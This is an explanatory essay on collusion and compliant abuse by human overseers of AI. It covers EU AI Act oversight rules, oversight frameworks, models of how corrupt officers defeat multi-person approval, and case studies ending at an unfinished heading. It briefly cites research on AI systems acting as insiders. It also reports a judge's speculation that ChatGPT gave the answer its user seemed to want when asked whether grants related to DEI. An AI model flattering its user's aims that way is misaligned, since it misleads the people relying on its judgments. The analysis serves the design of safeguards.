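# Insider collusion in the human oversight of AI

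## What is human oversight of AI, and why can overseers become the risk?

Human oversight of AI is people's power to monitor an AI system, correct or override its outputs, and stop it. An overseer is anyone who holds one of those powers, such as a benefits officer who decides whether to act on a fraud score or a company director who can halt the release of a model. Governments and companies rely on oversight because a person who knows the case may catch the system's mistakes, and because people tend to want a human to answer for decisions about their liberty or income.

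Most research on human oversight of AI examines whether overseers do the job well enough, since they may get tired, trust the system too much or not understand it. Much less research considers overseers who are capable and attentive but intend harm. A dishonest officer can use the power meant for correcting unfair decisions to reject an applicant whom the system treated fairly. If two or three officers agree to do this together, the checks they are supposed to make on each other become a formality.

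### What overseers can do under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 general law on AI, lists these powers in detail. The European Commission's *Article 14* page places it among the requirements for "high-risk" systems, the Act's category for AI that can seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers, the firms that develop such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use.

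Under paragraph 4, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. She must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it. She must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. These powers apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so not every system has to offer all of them. For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) also requires two people to confirm a match.

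As of October 2026 none of this is yet binding. The duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to *Article 14*, an unofficial edition whose editors checked it against the official text, the wording itself has not changed since adoption. The new dates depend on the kind of system:

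- From 2 December 2027 the duties cover systems that are high-risk because of their use. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, among them biometric identification, recruitment, access to public benefits and law enforcement.
- From 2 August 2028 they cover systems that are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, under the EU product laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Machinery has left this group, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the separate machinery regulation by the same date.

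A system put on the market before its application date is exempt from the rules unless its design changes significantly. However, if a system is meant for public authorities, its provider and its deployer (the organisation that uses it) must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same. A welfare office with an older system may therefore have no obligations under Article 14 until then.

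### Where overseers stand, and how they fail

Johann Laux classifies overseers by whether their judgment could change the initial decision. A first-degree overseer could change it, as when a moderator at Meta decides whether a flagged post stays online. A second-degree overseer can only correct a decision after it has been made. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about Facebook and Instagram, did this in 2022 when it restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that the company's partly automated system had removed.

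The line is less obvious in fully automated systems. A developer still chose the fraud probability above which a bank's system refuses a card payment, and that choice affects every refusal that follows. Laux would decide case by case whether such developers have oversight duties. They matter to the study of abuse because changing one threshold can have the same effect as thousands of individual overrides.

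Laux attributes failures of oversight to lack of competence or wrong incentives. An overseer who lacks competence cannot understand the system or judge its accuracy. Wrong incentives include boredom and lack of time as well as money and self-interest. Both problems can affect either degree of overseer. For example, an auditor who hopes the developer will hire him again has a second-degree incentive problem, even if he is a good statistician. Laux proposes six design principles that build distrust of overseers into institutions. Four apply to both degrees of overseer, and two apply only to the second.

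### Four conditions, and the one that bad faith defeats

"Wrong incentives" is too broad a category to show which safeguards would help. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give a more detailed account. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

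Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects; an overseer with a broken stop button lacks it. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to see which action would reduce it. Self-control means being able to decide on any available course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion, intoxication or a job too dull for anyone to concentrate on can prevent this. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard for the interests of the people involved. On this account, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, which gives the formula "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions".

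Their example of bad faith is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overwrites its output whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He has causal power because his changes take effect, he understands the rankings well enough to find the applicants he wants to push down, and nobody is coercing him. Only his intentions are wrong. He is fully responsible for his actions, and the university would be safer without his oversight.

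This limits what the usual remedies can do. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight and mark which condition each one affects. Five are features of technical design, including explanations of how the system works and outputs that are easy to read, and none of the five is marked as affecting fitting intentions. Better explanations improve epistemic access, which the racist in the admissions office already has. They may even help him, since an overseer who knows which outputs have weak support also knows which overrides will look reasonable.

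Sterz and colleagues think training could support all four conditions, including intentions, because it teaches overseers what the job requires. That should help someone who has misunderstood the role. It is hard to see how it would help with someone who understands the role and has agreed to abuse it for money, and it would also teach that person more about the system. The table is also conceptual, and the group says that parts of it need considerable empirical research.

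Accountability, meaning having to explain one's conduct, has mixed effects. It may keep overseers well-intentioned, but one who has to file a report after each override may let a bad output stand to avoid the report. If only overrides need explaining, a dishonest overseer can also do harm by approving an output he knows to be wrong, without having to justify the approval.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops and research into what makes work satisfying, has the same limitation. It acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with ill intentions or conflicting interests from overseeing badly, and suggests that motivating work could make good intentions more likely. That seems plausible for overseers who are bored or resentful, but much less so for those offered a bribe.

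The AI Act adds little on this point. Article 26(2), reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not mention good faith or freedom from conflicts of interest. Sterz and colleagues find that fitting intentions have "little direct equivalent" in the Act, though they note that its heavy penalties encourage compliance. Those penalties fall on operators, roughly the companies and authorities that supply or use the system, and an individual case officer would not normally be one. Bribery is a crime under other laws, but those laws can be enforced only after someone has found the bribe.

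### Oversight as something to attack

Security specialists have looked at the corrupt overseer more directly. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), most of them at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, treat human oversight like an IT application in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*. They analyse it with threat modelling, a standard exercise in which engineers examine a system from an attacker's point of view.

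They begin with a diagram of who sends what to whom among the users, the AI system, the overseers, the software they use, the overseers' superiors and an external advisory board. It marks a boundary wherever one party has greater powers than another. They then list what needs protecting, such as login credentials, user data, the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system, and the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues. Listing these conditions makes an overseer's good intentions an asset that an attacker can damage.

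The next step applies STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of attack: spoofing (using a false identity), tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have). Bribery and coercion come under repudiation, which Ditz and colleagues describe as performing prohibited operations, often helped by poor tracking of who did what. A bribe attacks the overseer's fitting intentions, and a threat attacks her self-control. Elsewhere they mention the extreme case in which an organisation hires a malicious overseer, who then deliberately undermines safety.

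The paper then offers six defences. Intrusion detection, encryption and network management are technical. Transparency means documenting the system's components and training data, and red teaming means having an independent group simulate attacks. The sixth defence, training, includes most of the paper's measures against bribery and coercion: lessons in recognising undue influence, rules on conflicts of interest with mandatory disclosure, and secure channels for whistleblowers.

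A bribed overseer who stays within the privileges she was granted sets off none of the technical defences. In this model, she performs "prohibited operations" and then, if she can, alters the log to hide them, but many bribes would require neither. Suppose someone pays a licensing officer to reject a competitor's application that the AI system recommended approving. She logs in under her own name, so there is no intrusion to detect. Encryption doesn't stop her, because she is authorised to read the files. She overrides the recommendation, which she is allowed to do, and types a reason. The log is accurate, and a red team looking for security flaws would find none in what she did.

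The paper's worked example, a system that helps eye doctors read retinal scans, has the same emphasis. It illustrates repudiation with an intruder who plugs a keystroke-injecting device into a consulting-room computer, and doesn't include a doctor who takes money to confirm a diagnosis. The summary table lists superiors as people an attacker might impersonate but omits them from the row on bribery, and none of the six categories covers overseers who collude with each other. Ditz and colleagues call their defences a minimal set and a starting point, and the transparency they recommend would make later audits easier. But their defences against an overseer who acts within her powers amount to disclosure rules and the hope that a colleague will speak up.

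### Collusion, compliant abuse and the smallest sufficient group

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider as a person who betrays trust by exploiting legitimate access, or intending to, in ways that could cause harm. The licensing officer fits this definition. The paper is mainly about AI systems that behave like insiders, but it draws on case histories of human ones. Most known insiders turned harmful after they joined rather than joining with that intent, so checks at hiring would miss many of them. Martin and Mercer also caution that there is limited evidence for much of personnel security.

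The licensing officer committed technically compliant abuse, which means she used a power within its written rules for a purpose other than the one it exists to serve. "Compliant" refers only to the procedure. Her conduct may well be criminal, and the racist in the admissions office is breaking discrimination law, but the system and the rulebook allowed every step they took.

Collusion is an agreement, usually secret, between two or more people to misuse powers that their organisation divided among them so that they would check each other. Collusion is not always compliant, since colluders can also forge documents or delete records. The smallest sufficient group is the fewest people whose agreement is enough to bring about an outcome through authorised steps. If that group is one person, compliant abuse does not need collusion.

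In an imaginary benefits office, an AI system flags suspicious claims. One officer can clear a flag alone, but stopping a payment takes the officer and a supervisor. If the claimant appeals, a reviewer decides. The smallest group that can let a false claim through is therefore one person. Stopping an honest claimant's payment takes two people, and keeping it stopped through an appeal takes three. These numbers stay the same even if the office employs four hundred people.

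Formally, let R be the set of authorised routes to an outcome, and let P(r) be the set of people whose agreement route r needs. The size of the smallest sufficient group is the minimum of |P(r)| over all r in R. If a rule for staff absences lets the supervisor stop payments alone, this size falls from two to one, even if every other route still needs two people. Someone who holds two posts counts once, because P(r) contains people, not posts.

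In an honest error, the overseer wants the right result but misses it, usually because she lacks knowledge or has bad information. Automation bias is also honest, at least at first. In the definition that Sterz and colleagues quote, people use the machine's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The overseer has stopped checking for herself, though nobody asked her to stop. Abuse differs from both because it involves what Martin and Mercer call intentionality, which means acting deliberately while knowing that the act is illicit and could do harm.

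After a long run without visible mistakes, overseers can develop "learned carelessness", which Sterz and colleagues allow might count as a failure of intention as well as of self-control. Unlike a colluder, though, a careless overseer has made no agreement with anyone, and training or a better-designed job has a fair chance of restoring her attention. Her mistakes also match the system's, because she accepts whatever it suggests, whereas colluders accept its output when it suits them and override it when it doesn't.

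A single case file may not show whether an officer was negligent or bribed. One officer approves a wrong output because she has stopped reading the cases, and another because somebody paid her to. Both files show an authorised person accepting the system's recommendation, and if anyone asks, the second officer can say that she trusted the system.

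## How can a few officers produce unjust outcomes without breaking a rule?

When an office uses AI to sort its cases, its staff still make many choices, such as how high a risk score must be before a case gets attention and which of those cases to open first. Written rules can specify who makes each choice and what that person must record, but they can't determine the right choice in every case. If they could, the office wouldn't need staff to use their judgment. Officers can therefore abuse that discretion without breaking a rule.

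### Six powers, and who else must agree

The table lists six powers of this kind in an office that uses a risk score to help decide on benefits, licences or grants. The last column applies to an office with no special safeguards, though many real offices will have some.

| Power | Proper use | Bad-faith use | Who else must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold, the score above which the system flags a case | Matching the number of flags to the real risk and to the staff available | Lowering it for a district or group the officer wants to harm, or raising it to shield one | Nobody, if the office treats it as a technical setting; otherwise a manager |
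| Choosing cases for review | Taking the riskiest cases and a random sample of the rest | Examining only people the officer dislikes, or never reaching a friend's case | Nobody, if the officer controls her own queue |
| Overriding the output | Correcting a wrong score or recommendation | Refusing a sound application or approving an unsound one | Nobody, unless overrides need a supervisor's signature |
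| Granting exceptions | Relieving someone whom a general rule would treat harshly | Granting them to friends and withholding them from strangers with the same claim | A supervisor to grant one; nobody to withhold one |
| Assigning reviewers | Matching cases to expertise and sharing out the work | Sending a case to an accomplice, or to a colleague who signs everything | The accomplice; a careless colleague need not know |
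| Closing complaints | Ending complaints that are unfounded or repeat an earlier one | Dismissing valid complaints as unfounded or late | Nobody, until the complainant turns to an outside body |

It usually takes fewer colluding officers to favour a claimant unfairly than to harm one unfairly, because a claimant who gains has no reason to complain. A claimant who wrongly loses her payments may well complain, and unless she gives up first, the group then needs the cooperation of whoever handles the complaint.

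The powers also leave different records. An override is recorded in one person's file with a reason that a colleague can check against the facts, but a change of threshold isn't recorded in anyone's file. A claimant who loses his payments after such a change gets a letter about the refusal, but he can't learn from it that his score would not have been flagged a month earlier.

Several of the abuses in the table are failures to act. An officer who never handles a friend's case, or who doesn't offer a stranger the exception she would offer a friend, may not have to fill in a form. If the office asks for reasons only when officers act, it will have no record of why she didn't.

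Choosing cases in bad faith can be unjust even when every decision that follows is correct. Suppose an officer reviews only the claims from one street, finds real mistakes in a tenth of them, and correctly demands repayment. The people on that street still have a grievance, because claimants elsewhere made the same mistakes and kept the money. A supervisor who rechecks the decisions one by one will find nothing wrong. To see the unfairness, she would have to compare the people the officer reviewed with the people he left alone.

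Courts can annul a decision that an official made for an improper purpose, but someone has to suspect that the purpose was improper before a court can examine it.

### Three officers in a benefits office

This invented example uses a benefits office that is larger than the one described earlier and has weaker checks, since a caseworker can refuse a claim alone. The office serves 40,000 claimants across a city, 2,000 of them in one district. In a normal year the risk score flags 5% of claimants, and caseworkers refuse 10% of those flagged. That makes 2,000 flags and 200 refusals across the city. If the district resembles the rest of the city, it accounts for 100 of the flags and 10 of the refusals.

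Three officers then agree to act together. Suppose a property developer is paying them, because tenants who lose benefits fall behind on rent and move out. An analyst whose job includes adjusting each district's threshold lowers the one for this district until the score flags 10% of its claimants. The district's caseworker refuses 20% of them, and a complaints officer dismisses the complaints.

The number of refusals is the number of claimants multiplied by the share flagged and by the share of flagged claimants who are refused. In a normal year, the district refuses 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 10 claimants. Under the agreement, it refuses 2,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 40. The table shows what the analyst and the caseworker would achieve separately and together.

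| | Share flagged in the district | Share of flagged claimants refused | District refusals | City refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 5% | 10% | 10 | 200 |
| Only the analyst cheats | 10% | 10% | 20 | 210 |
| Only the caseworker cheats | 5% | 20% | 20 | 210 |
| Both cheat | 10% | 20% | 40 | 230 |

Either of them acting alone adds 10 refusals. Together they add 30, because the caseworker applies his doubled refusal rate to twice as many people. Neither has to do anything extreme, because each only doubles a figure that probably varies between districts and years anyway.

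The city's total rises by only 15%, from 200 refusals to 230, because the other 38,000 claimants still receive 190. A manager who watches that total could put the rise down to a bad winter or a new member of staff. Meanwhile, refusals in the district have quadrupled, so one-twentieth of the city's claimants now receive more than a sixth of its refusals.

The caseworker's refusal rate is a better clue, but only someone who understands the threshold would notice it. If the score measures risk at all, the 100 people added by the lower threshold are less risky than the 100 already flagged. An honest caseworker should refuse fewer than one in ten of the added people, so his overall rate should fall below 10%. Here it rose to 20%. The table also overstates the effect of the analyst's change alone, which would add fewer than 10 refusals if the caseworker were honest.

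The complaints officer changes none of these figures, but he affects how many of the 40 refusals stand. An honest officer would uphold complaints about some of the extra refusals, and a manager might ask why so many came from one caseworker. With him in the group, the complaints register shows only that complaints have risen and that nearly all were recorded as unfounded.

Each of the three officers can cite a rule that permits their action. The analyst is allowed to adjust thresholds to local conditions, and she cites a rise in fraud. The caseworker is allowed to refuse a claim if the evidence is insufficient, which is a matter of judgment. The complaints officer is allowed to dismiss a complaint that contains nothing new. Their stated reasons are lies, but they look the same on the form as honest ones. The caseworker can also partly defend his refusals by pointing out that the system flagged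 each person he refused.

The caseworker and the complaints officer are the smallest group that can wrongly refuse a claim and have the refusal survive a complaint. They could manage 20 such refusals a year without the analyst. Her help doubles that number, though she never opens a claimant's file.

### Two judges in Pennsylvania

Real cases are less clear-cut than this. Only one of the four below has led to a conviction for a corrupt agreement, and that case did not involve AI.

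Michael Conahan was the president judge of the Luzerne County court in Pennsylvania, and Mark Ciavarella heard its juvenile cases. In the early 2000s Conahan used his control of the court's budget to end funding for the county's own juvenile detention centre, which left the court dependent on privately owned ones. Ciavarella sent children away for minor offences. He ordered one teenager into three months' placement for making a web page that mocked her assistant principal. The builder of the private centres and one of their co-owners paid the two judges about $2.8 million.

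Their powers complemented each other, much as the analyst's and the caseworker's do. Conahan's budget decision did not itself detain anyone, but without it Ciavarella's harsh sentencing would have filled a public detention center, and no private owner would have profited.

The courts established much of this. Conahan pleaded guilty to racketeering conspiracy in 2010, so "collusion" fairly describes what he did. In 2011 a federal jury convicted Ciavarella of fraud and other crimes on 12 of 39 counts and acquitted him on the rest, including the extortion counts. A federal judge set aside three of those convictions in 2018. The verdict did not establish that the judges received a fee for each child, although the press called the affair "kids for cash".

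The two judges did break rules. Both concealed the payments, and Ciavarella heard the cases of many children who had no lawyer without checking, as the law required, that they understood what they were giving up by going without one. In 2009 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court threw out thousands of his juvenile rulings. But Ciavarella did have the power to send a child to detention, and anyone who read a single order could have taken it for the work of a severe judge.

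### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone, it has to decide whether to hold that person while the deportation case goes on. A program called the Risk Classification Assessment awards points for facts in the person's record, such as how he entered the country, and rates his risk of flight and his danger to the public as low, medium or high. It then makes a recommendation to an officer, who decides. This points system is much simpler than most of what people now call AI, but the officer is in a similar position to the caseworker with a risk score.

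In February 2020 detainees brought a class action against ICE's New York office. *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Hellerstein, 2020) summarises their complaint. The tool could at first recommend release without payment, release on bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. ICE removed the bond option from 2015 and the release option in mid-2017, which left detention as the only substantive recommendation.

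ICE has not contested the 2017 change. Its own witness testified that the New York office was still using the altered tool in November 2020 and took its recommendations into account, according to *Petitioners’ Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce*, a 2020 brief by the detainees' lawyers, Belsher, Hodgson and colleagues. When ICE announced the change to its field offices, it explained that the tool's recommendations would now comply with President Trump's 2017 executive orders, which called for stricter enforcement of immigration law, according to a message quoted in the brief.

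The lawyers also allege that the scoring changed. A total of 10 points puts someone in the high-risk category. Before June 2017, they say, a person who had entered the country unlawfully received 14 points if he had come after 2014, none if he had come earlier, and 1 if the date was unknown. Afterwards, all three groups appear to have received 14. Someone who had crossed the border unlawfully in 1995 would have gone from no points for his entry to a high-risk rating on that fact alone. Changing the points has the same effect as lowering a threshold, and an officer who saw only the final rating could not have noticed it. The detainees base this account on scoring rules that ICE had to hand over.

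The figures on the New York office's decisions are much more reliable because they come from ICE's own data. From January 2013 to 5 June 2017, the office released about 16% of the people whose cases it decided and offered bond to another 13%. From 6 June 2017 to September 2019, it released under 2% and offered bond to 4 people out of 6,901. Among people the tool rated low for both flight risk and danger, the share detained without bond rose from about 53% to more than 96%.

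ICE denied that it had a policy of releasing nobody. It argued that a supervisory officer made the final decision in each case after using the tool, and that most of the people it arrested had criminal convictions or charges. Hellerstein answered that ICE had not shown that the mix of people it arrested changed suddenly around 2017, so their records couldn't explain the sudden change in its decisions. In a preliminary ruling, he found that the detainees would likely prove that the policy existed, and he ordered the office not to apply stricter standards than it had before June 2017. ICE appealed and then withdrew the appeal in October 2020, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*.

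After the ruling, ICE gave its New York officers a worksheet for recording the reasons for each decision. The agency's witness testified that this was the only change to the procedure, and that nobody was assigned to review the completed worksheets. When asked about a sheet that listed a single factor, she said the officer might have considered others and not written them down. If so, nobody could tell from the worksheets whether an officer had weighed a case properly.

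The two sides settled in March 2022. The settlement requires officers to document an assessment of each individual and consider special vulnerabilities such as a disability, according to *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* by The Bronx Defenders, one of the organisations that represent the detainees. The detainees' lawyers went back to court in March 2025, alleging that the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). The judge found the office in "noncompliance" with the settlement, Newsday reported. He cited figures showing that since March 2022 only 0.8% of cases had ended in release and 0.4% in bond.

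The pressure in this case came from the top of the government, and ICE announced the new settings to its own staff. None of these rulings describes a secret agreement between officers. The case belongs here because, after the change, an officer could still release anyone he was legally entitled to release, and each file recorded a decision by an authorised person. The journal article *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* compares decisions from before and after the 2017 change, which was sudden enough to separate its effect from slower trends. It finds that removing the release recommendation cut releases from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

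New York's fall was much steeper than that. The comparison is rough because the figures count different things, but it suggests that something besides the tool also contributed to the fall in that office. Officers may also have influenced the tool. *The Human Factor* (Koulish, 2019) draws on 1.4 million detention cases from 2012 to 2016 and reports evidence that officers' preferences explain changes to the tool. If that is right, an agency can end up adjusting its software to suit the people who are supposed to correct it.

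### Humanities grants and a question to ChatGPT

In early April 2025, more than 1,400 holders of US humanities grants, worth more than $100 million in total, learned that their funding was over. The notices carried the name of Michael McDonald, then acting chairman of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that awards the grants. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon (2026), the federal judge who decided the case, draws on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to describe in detail how the notices came about.

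President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI as high, medium, low or not applicable. Then Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, both in their twenties, arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the Executive Office of the President. Neither had worked with grants before.

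Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer yes or no and give a reason in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI for it, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

The words "at all" set a very low threshold, since almost any humanities project relates to somebody's culture or history. ChatGPT answered yes for a study of how the plastics industry had persuaded American cities to rewrite their building codes. It also answered yes for a plan to digitise old books with movable flaps, on the ground that this promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". McMahon speculated that ChatGPT might have inferred what Fox was looking for and supplied it, but nobody tested this.

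Fox put the answers into the spreadsheet that went to McDonald, who did not know that ChatGPT had written them. On 1 April McDonald asked DOGE to spare the grants whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, but acknowledged in the same email that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the request. Fox had also written to McDonald that they were "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later admitted that there had been no such pressure from the White House; the claim was a tactic to speed things up.

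DOGE staff drafted the notices, and Fox sent them from an address outside NEH. McDonald let them use his name but testified that he had not typed the signature. The cancellation lists contained about 1,477 grants. Only about 40 of the awards made under President Biden survived, many of them for the papers of figures such as George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She permanently barred the government from giving them any effect, and the NEH has begun to restore the grants, according to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

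Under the ruling, the people who made the decisions had no right to make them, so this was not technically compliant abuse, although it looked compliant at first. A grant holder received a notice in the acting chairman's name that cited a termination clause in her grant agreement. When the grant holders sued, the government produced 27 documents as its full record of the decision, none of which mentioned ChatGPT or showed who had chosen the grants. On the evidence then available, the court concluded that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to win on the question of DOGE's authority. About 3,700 further documents and the sworn testimony changed that conclusion.

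McMahon did not call the terminations collusion. The government maintained that it was carrying out the President's published orders and that McDonald had made the final decision. McDonald's role matters most for anyone designing checks. The statute gave the power over grants to the NEH's chairman, advised by a council of experts, but in practice two people from another body could terminate grants once he had let them use his name.

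### A car search in San Diego

San Diego's police have about 500 cameras, supplied by the company Flock, that read number plates automatically and show where a car has been. In August 2025 the department's internal affairs investigators were looking into an officer whose colleagues suspected he had started a sexual relationship with a woman he met on a domestic violence call. According to the local public broadcaster KPBS, an investigator asked the sergeant who supervised the camera unit to search for the woman's car and the officer's, to find out whether they had been in the same place.

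The search found no sign of the two cars together. The system keeps data for only 30 days, and the visit described in the investigation report was in March. The investigation nonetheless upheld six allegations against the officer, including that he had taken the woman's number from police notes and gone to her home while on duty. 10News reported that he no longer works for the department.

The department has used the cameras in six internal investigations and regards all of them as proper. Its use policy permits searches for "legitimate purposes", and its procedures permit them for "official investigations". A spokesperson said that these purposes "are not limited to criminal matters". Both documents give examples, such as finding stolen cars and missing people, and state that the list is not complete. Neither document mentions investigations of staff.

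Ted Womack Jr., vice chair of the Privacy Advisory Board, which oversees the city's use of surveillance technology, disagrees. He pointed out that the woman was not a suspect in anything and said the search "definitely sounds like a violation of the use policy". The police union also objected, on behalf of the officers whose cars the department had tracked. It said it had understood that the cameras were for criminal investigations and public safety. The department replied that the union had signed off on the technology in late 2023. A city councillor who had supported the cameras called for an audit and for the programme's suspension.

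Neither news report mentions a court ruling or any claim that the investigators had a private motive. They were pursuing a colleague who had exploited a victim of domestic violence. But the same wording would also cover people with worse intentions. One officer asked for the search and another ran it, and both could truthfully have entered "official investigation" as the reason. Two officers who wanted to follow a former partner could open an investigation and enter the same words, and a colleague who checked only the stated reason would see no difference. The department and the board would have had much less to argue about if the policy had said whether staff investigations count and whose cars they may include.

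## Does requiring several people to approve stop collusion?

The car search in San Diego took two people. Organisations often divide tasks like this on purpose, so that a dishonest employee can't complete a fraud alone. This is called separation of duties. Accountants try to have different employees authorise a transaction, hold the money or goods, keep the records, and check the records against what is actually there. A clerk who both receives cheques and writes off unpaid bills could pocket a customer's cheque and then cancel the debt.

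Banks build a version of this, called maker-checker, into their software. One employee, the maker, enters a payment, and another, the checker, has to confirm it before the bank sends the money. They don't need to meet or work at the same time. The two-person rule is stricter because both people must act together. In an American Minuteman missile crew, each officer can open only one of the two locks on the safe that holds the authentication codes, and the two launch key slots are too far apart for one person to reach both. The US Air Force also requires each person to know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

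Requiring a second approval raises the number of people needed for an unjust decision from one to two, but only if the second person examines the case properly. An office can easily lose this safeguard. A checker who sees only a name, a risk score and an "approve" button can confirm that her colleague made a decision, but not that it was fair. If she signs whatever arrives, her colleague can still make an unjust decision alone.

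### Two people for a face match

The AI Act requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a street camera with a list of wanted people. Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not cover systems that only check a claimed identity, such as passport gates, or risk scores for benefits or recruitment.

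The two-person rule also exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if EU or national law considers the check disproportionate. These are the fields where a false match is most likely to deprive someone of her liberty, so her protection depends heavily on the laws of the country she is in.

Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, makes the check even less demanding. The two people may come from the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and it can be enough for the system to log their verifications automatically. An operator and a close friend who reports to the same manager could therefore satisfy the rule. The rule also appears not to cover matches that nobody acts on, so an operator who recognises a friend on the watchlist could dismiss the alert alone.

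The Act does not explain why face matches need two people when other high-risk decisions need only one. Laux, writing about the Commission's draft, suggests reading the rule as a guard against bad incentives. He borrows the idea from the criminologist John Braithwaite, who sees a jury of twelve as a way to allow for some jurors being corrupt. Laux argues that if the aim were better judgement, the rule should require a third person, because pooling only two opinions almost never improves accuracy.

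Two people voting can only agree or tie, but requiring both to confirm a match can reduce false confirmations. If each of them wrongly confirms 5% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 0.25%. They will also reject more true matches, and two people looking at the same blurred image will probably make some of the same mistakes. Even so, the rule could reduce honest errors as well as corruption. It is an incomplete guard against corruption, though, because it does not address who picks the second person.

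### The chance of finding a willing partner

A simple model shows how much that choice matters. Suppose an office has fifty officers, each with a 2% chance (an invented figure) of being willing to collude, independently of the others. One willing officer wants to refuse a claim in bad faith and needs a colleague's signature.

If the office assigns the colleague at random, his chance of getting one who is willing to collude is 2%. If he can tell who is willing and choose his colleague, he fails only when all 49 colleagues are honest. The probability of that is 0.98^49, or about 37%, so he succeeds about 63% of the time.

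He may not be able to tell, in which case he has to ask. Let p be the probability that a colleague is willing, and let q be the probability that an honest colleague reports the approach, which ends the scheme. Each time he asks, one of three things happens:

- The colleague agrees, with probability p.
- The colleague refuses and reports him, with probability (1 − p)q.
- The colleague refuses but keeps quiet, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), and he moves on to the next person.

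Only an agreement or a report ends the search. In a large office, the chance that the agreement comes first is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)q).

With p = 0.02, this is about 17% if one honest colleague in ten would report him, and about 4% if half would. An office of fifty is large enough for the formula to hold at these values. The last column of the table also reflects that only one officer in fifty would try.

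| How the officer gets the second signature | Chance that a willing officer succeeds | Chance that any given officer is willing and succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| He doesn't need one | 100% | 1 in 50 |
| He picks a colleague and can tell who is willing | 63% | about 1 in 80 |
| He asks around, and 10% of honest colleagues would report him | 17% | about 1 in 300 |
| He asks around, and 50% would report him | 4% | about 1 in 1,300 |
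| The office assigns a colleague at random | 2% | 1 in 2,500 |

If the officer can pick an accomplice he already knows, the second signature achieves very little. If he has to ask a stranger, somebody reports him in all but 17% of cases, and most people would not risk their job on those odds. A careful colluder, however, would avoid an open proposal. He might start with a joke or a small favour that he could later explain away, which gives an honest colleague less to report.

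The model assumes that each officer's willingness to collude is independent of the others'. That assumption fails for friends who joined together, or for a team that resents the same group of claimants. If ρ is the correlation between two officers' willingness, the chance that a willing officer's randomly assigned colleague is also willing becomes p + ρ(1 − p). A correlation of 0.3 raises this chance from 2% to 31%. Loyalty also makes people less likely to report each other. If only 1% of honest colleagues would report an approach, an officer who asks his 49 colleagues in turn has about a 52% chance of finding a partner before anyone reports him.

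A common boss is worse, because the boss can obtain both signatures. If a manager tells an officer to refuse a claim and tells the approver to sign, the form has two names on it, but the manager alone made the decision. Adding a third subordinate would not change that. The missile crews have the same limitation. Both officers check that a launch order is authentic, but no second person has to approve the president's decision to give it. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering after he asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president.

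The officer may not need an accomplice. If 2% of approvers would collude and a fifth of the honest ones sign without reading, a randomly chosen approver will give him the signature he needs with probability 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2, or about 22%. About 90% of those signatures would come from people who never agreed to collude. An AI system could increase the share of honest approvers who sign without reading. When the system has flagged a claimant and a colleague has already refused her claim, the approver sees two apparent reasons to agree and may sign without checking further.

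Random assignment also works less well against an officer who doesn't mind whom he harms. If one of his 49 colleagues is an accomplice, she will be the approver in about four of every 200 cases. He can handle the rest honestly and wait for those four, provided he learns who the approver is before he decides. The office can prevent this by drawing the approver's name only after he has recorded his decision. It should also stop him from withdrawing a case and resubmitting it to get a new approver. If honest approvers merely declined to sign, trying ten different approvers would give him about a 20% chance of reaching his accomplice.

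### When the approver gives way

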